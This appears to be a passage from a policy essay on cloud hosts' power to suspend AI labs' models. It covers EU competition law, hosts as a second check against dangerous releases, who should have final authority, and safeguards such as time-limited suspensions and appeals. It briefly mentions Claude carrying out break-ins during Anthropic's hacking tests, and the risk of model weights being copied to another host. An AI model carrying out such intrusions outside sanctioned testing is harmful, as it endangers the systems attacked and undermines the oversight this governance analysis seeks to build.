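The two European laws protect customers in the EU, so they would help a lab such as France's Mistral more clearly than they would help Anthropic with machines it rents in America. None of the three measures is designed to make a host justify a suspension. The Commission seems aware that its rules may not suit this market, since it opened a third inquiry in November 2025 into whether the Digital Markets Act can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

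Opponents think designation would be excessive. ICLE (2026), an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the Data Act already deals with switching, and that Britain chose voluntary promises after examining the same companies on a fuller record. The British example is less persuasive because the investigation that produced that record had recommended the stronger option. ICLE argues more convincingly that if the Commission can designate companies that miss its own thresholds, "gatekeeper" could come to mean little more than a large company.

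### What already restrains a host

Competition makes hosts answer to their customers to some extent. The law firm Steptoe points out that no company has a monopoly on cloud computing, since Alibaba, Google, IBM and Oracle compete with AWS and Azure. A host that treated one lab badly would give other labs a reason to leave. Competition protects a small developer well, because it can find a few hundred chips elsewhere. A lab that needs hundreds of thousands would get less help in the first months after parting with its host, when it would be losing customers.

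Courts and shareholders can restrain hosts too. Suing seems to have helped Nayara but not Parler, and investors joined the pressure on Microsoft over Unit 8200. But shareholders mostly want profit, and might well approve if a host used its position to get better terms from a lab. Regulators work too slowly to help during a dispute, as the CMA's inquiry shows. These pressures probably discourage a host from mistreating labs for years, but they do less to prevent a sudden, damaging decision.

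Another reply is that the labs themselves answer to few people. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders on most matters, and OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 only for him to return within days. If a lab's leaders decide to make a reckless release, a host may be one of the few organisations able to stop them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab would fail to stop 20% of dangerous releases and its host would fail to stop 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases, so adding the host as a second check halves the share of dangerous releases that get through. But if the lab also wrongly stops 2% of safe models and the host wrongly stops 5%, the share of safe models stopped by at least one of them is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or about 7%.

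The calculation assumes that the lab and the host make mistakes independently. A host that owns part of the lab and earns money when people use the lab's models has some of the same reasons to overlook a danger. If the host failed whenever the lab did, the share of dangerous releases would stay at 20%, and the host could still cause wrongful stops. A host with no shares in the lab would be a better check, unless it sold a competing model.

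### Who should have the final say?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, compares two answers to this question. The first, which Wang calls "frontier-provider sovereignty", is that the lab should have special authority because it knows its model best and sees new dangers first. Wang cites Anthropic's safety policy and recent writing by its chief executive, Amodei, as the clearest examples. The second view gives the final say over each important action to the organisation that uses the model and has to live with the result.

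Wang argues that a lab may deserve an emergency veto over releasing a catastrophically dangerous model. But it shouldn't decide whether a bank's AI agent may send a client's documents to an outside law firm, because only the bank knows whether it has approved that firm. Wang compares the lab with the organisation using the model on six criteria, including who bears the consequences and who understands the context, and rates the lab higher on only one, the ability to see a new danger early. These ratings are Wang's own judgements, and Wang also promotes a particular system for recording approvals like the bank's.

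Hosts would score poorly on the same criteria. Under its standard terms, AWS would bear little of the loss from a wrongful suspension. It usually knows less than the customer about what an agent is doing, and less than the lab about what the model can do. On Wang's reasoning, a host has a weak claim to the final say over a release or an ordinary business decision, though it may still be the right company to carry out someone else's decision.

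In practice, no lab fully controls whether its models are available. Anthropic can refuse to release a model, but it couldn't keep Fable on sale in June against the government's wishes. A lab also can't always withdraw a model on its own, since it may need a platform to remove the model or a licensee to stop using it. A lab, a host and a government can each stop much of a model's use, so the model stays fully available only if all of them allow it.

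### Rules against abuse, and what they cost in an emergency

Governments or the parties to a contract could limit how hosts use this power. Some limits would hardly slow a host in an emergency, but others could prevent it from acting at all.

| Rule | Abuse it would make harder | Effect on an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| The host publishes its grounds for suspension | Inventing a reason afterwards | No delay, but the list might omit a new kind of danger |
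| The host gives notice with reasons | Hiding a commercial or political motive | Advance notice gives time to copy the weights; reasons given afterwards cause no delay |
| An outside body confirms the danger | Acting as judge in a rival's case | Serious delay if the host has to wait for the answer |
| Suspensions expire after a set time | Leaving a lab offline while a dispute drags on | No delay, but a dangerous model might come back too soon |
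| The lab can appeal | Leaving mistakes uncorrected | No delay if the model stays off during the appeal |
| The host must serve all lawful customers on equal terms | Dropping or disadvantaging a competitor | Could forbid a host to stop a model that is dangerous but legal |

Advance notice is risky because a thief with even an hour's warning could take the weights to another host. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. A well-known lab probably has copies elsewhere already, so giving it notice would be less risky. Notice might even help, because the lab could move hospitals and other vulnerable customers to a different model first.

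Outside confirmation could also come too late. If a host had noticed one of Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests and asked a panel to confirm it, a reply two days later would have come after the attack ended.

A better arrangement would let the host act first and justify itself soon afterwards. For example, the host could suspend a model on its own authority for up to 72 hours, but would have to send the lab its reasons within 24 hours. Service would resume after 72 hours unless an outside body had confirmed the danger. The lab could appeal that finding, but the model would stay off during the appeal. The rules would also have to prevent the host from repeating the suspension on the same evidence.

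A mistaken three-day interruption could still cost Anthropic about $130 million in revenue if the host carried a third of its business. Making the host pay for every mistake would discourage it from acting on good but incomplete evidence. If it had to pay only when it lacked reasonable grounds, it would be freer to act as a precaution, but the lab would bear the cost of honest mistakes.

Choosing the outside body is just as difficult. A competing lab would have the expertise but would share the host's conflict of interest. An American agency could see secret evidence, but a French lab might not trust it after June. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that officials can have their own motives. A panel of independent experts would need access to unreleased models and would have to be on call at night and at weekends.

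A duty to give reasons would also help if a host suspended a lab at an official's private request. The law could let the government delay disclosure briefly where secrecy was essential, but the lab would eventually learn whom to challenge.

Even with all these limits on suspension, hosts could put pressure on their customers in other ways. SpaceX could end its contract with Anthropic by giving notice, Amazon could deliver new machines late, and Google could raise its prices when a contract came up for renewal. Only a duty to serve customers on equal terms would address such conduct.

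The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has published a proposal for such "cloud neutrality" under the Digital Markets Act. The proposal would also stop a gatekeeper from tying customers to its own system for signing in and managing permissions. That would make it easier for customers to leave, but it could also remove one of the quickest ways to block a single dangerous customer. Without another way to do this, the host might have to shut down the machines and cut off everyone who used them.

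A neutrality rule would also need a safety exception. If the exception covered only illegal activity, a host would have to keep serving a model that was dangerous but legal. If it covered anything the host considered dangerous, the host could use it as a pretext for acting against a competitor. Lawmakers could limit the exception to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an attack in progress, and require outside confirmation of the danger within days.
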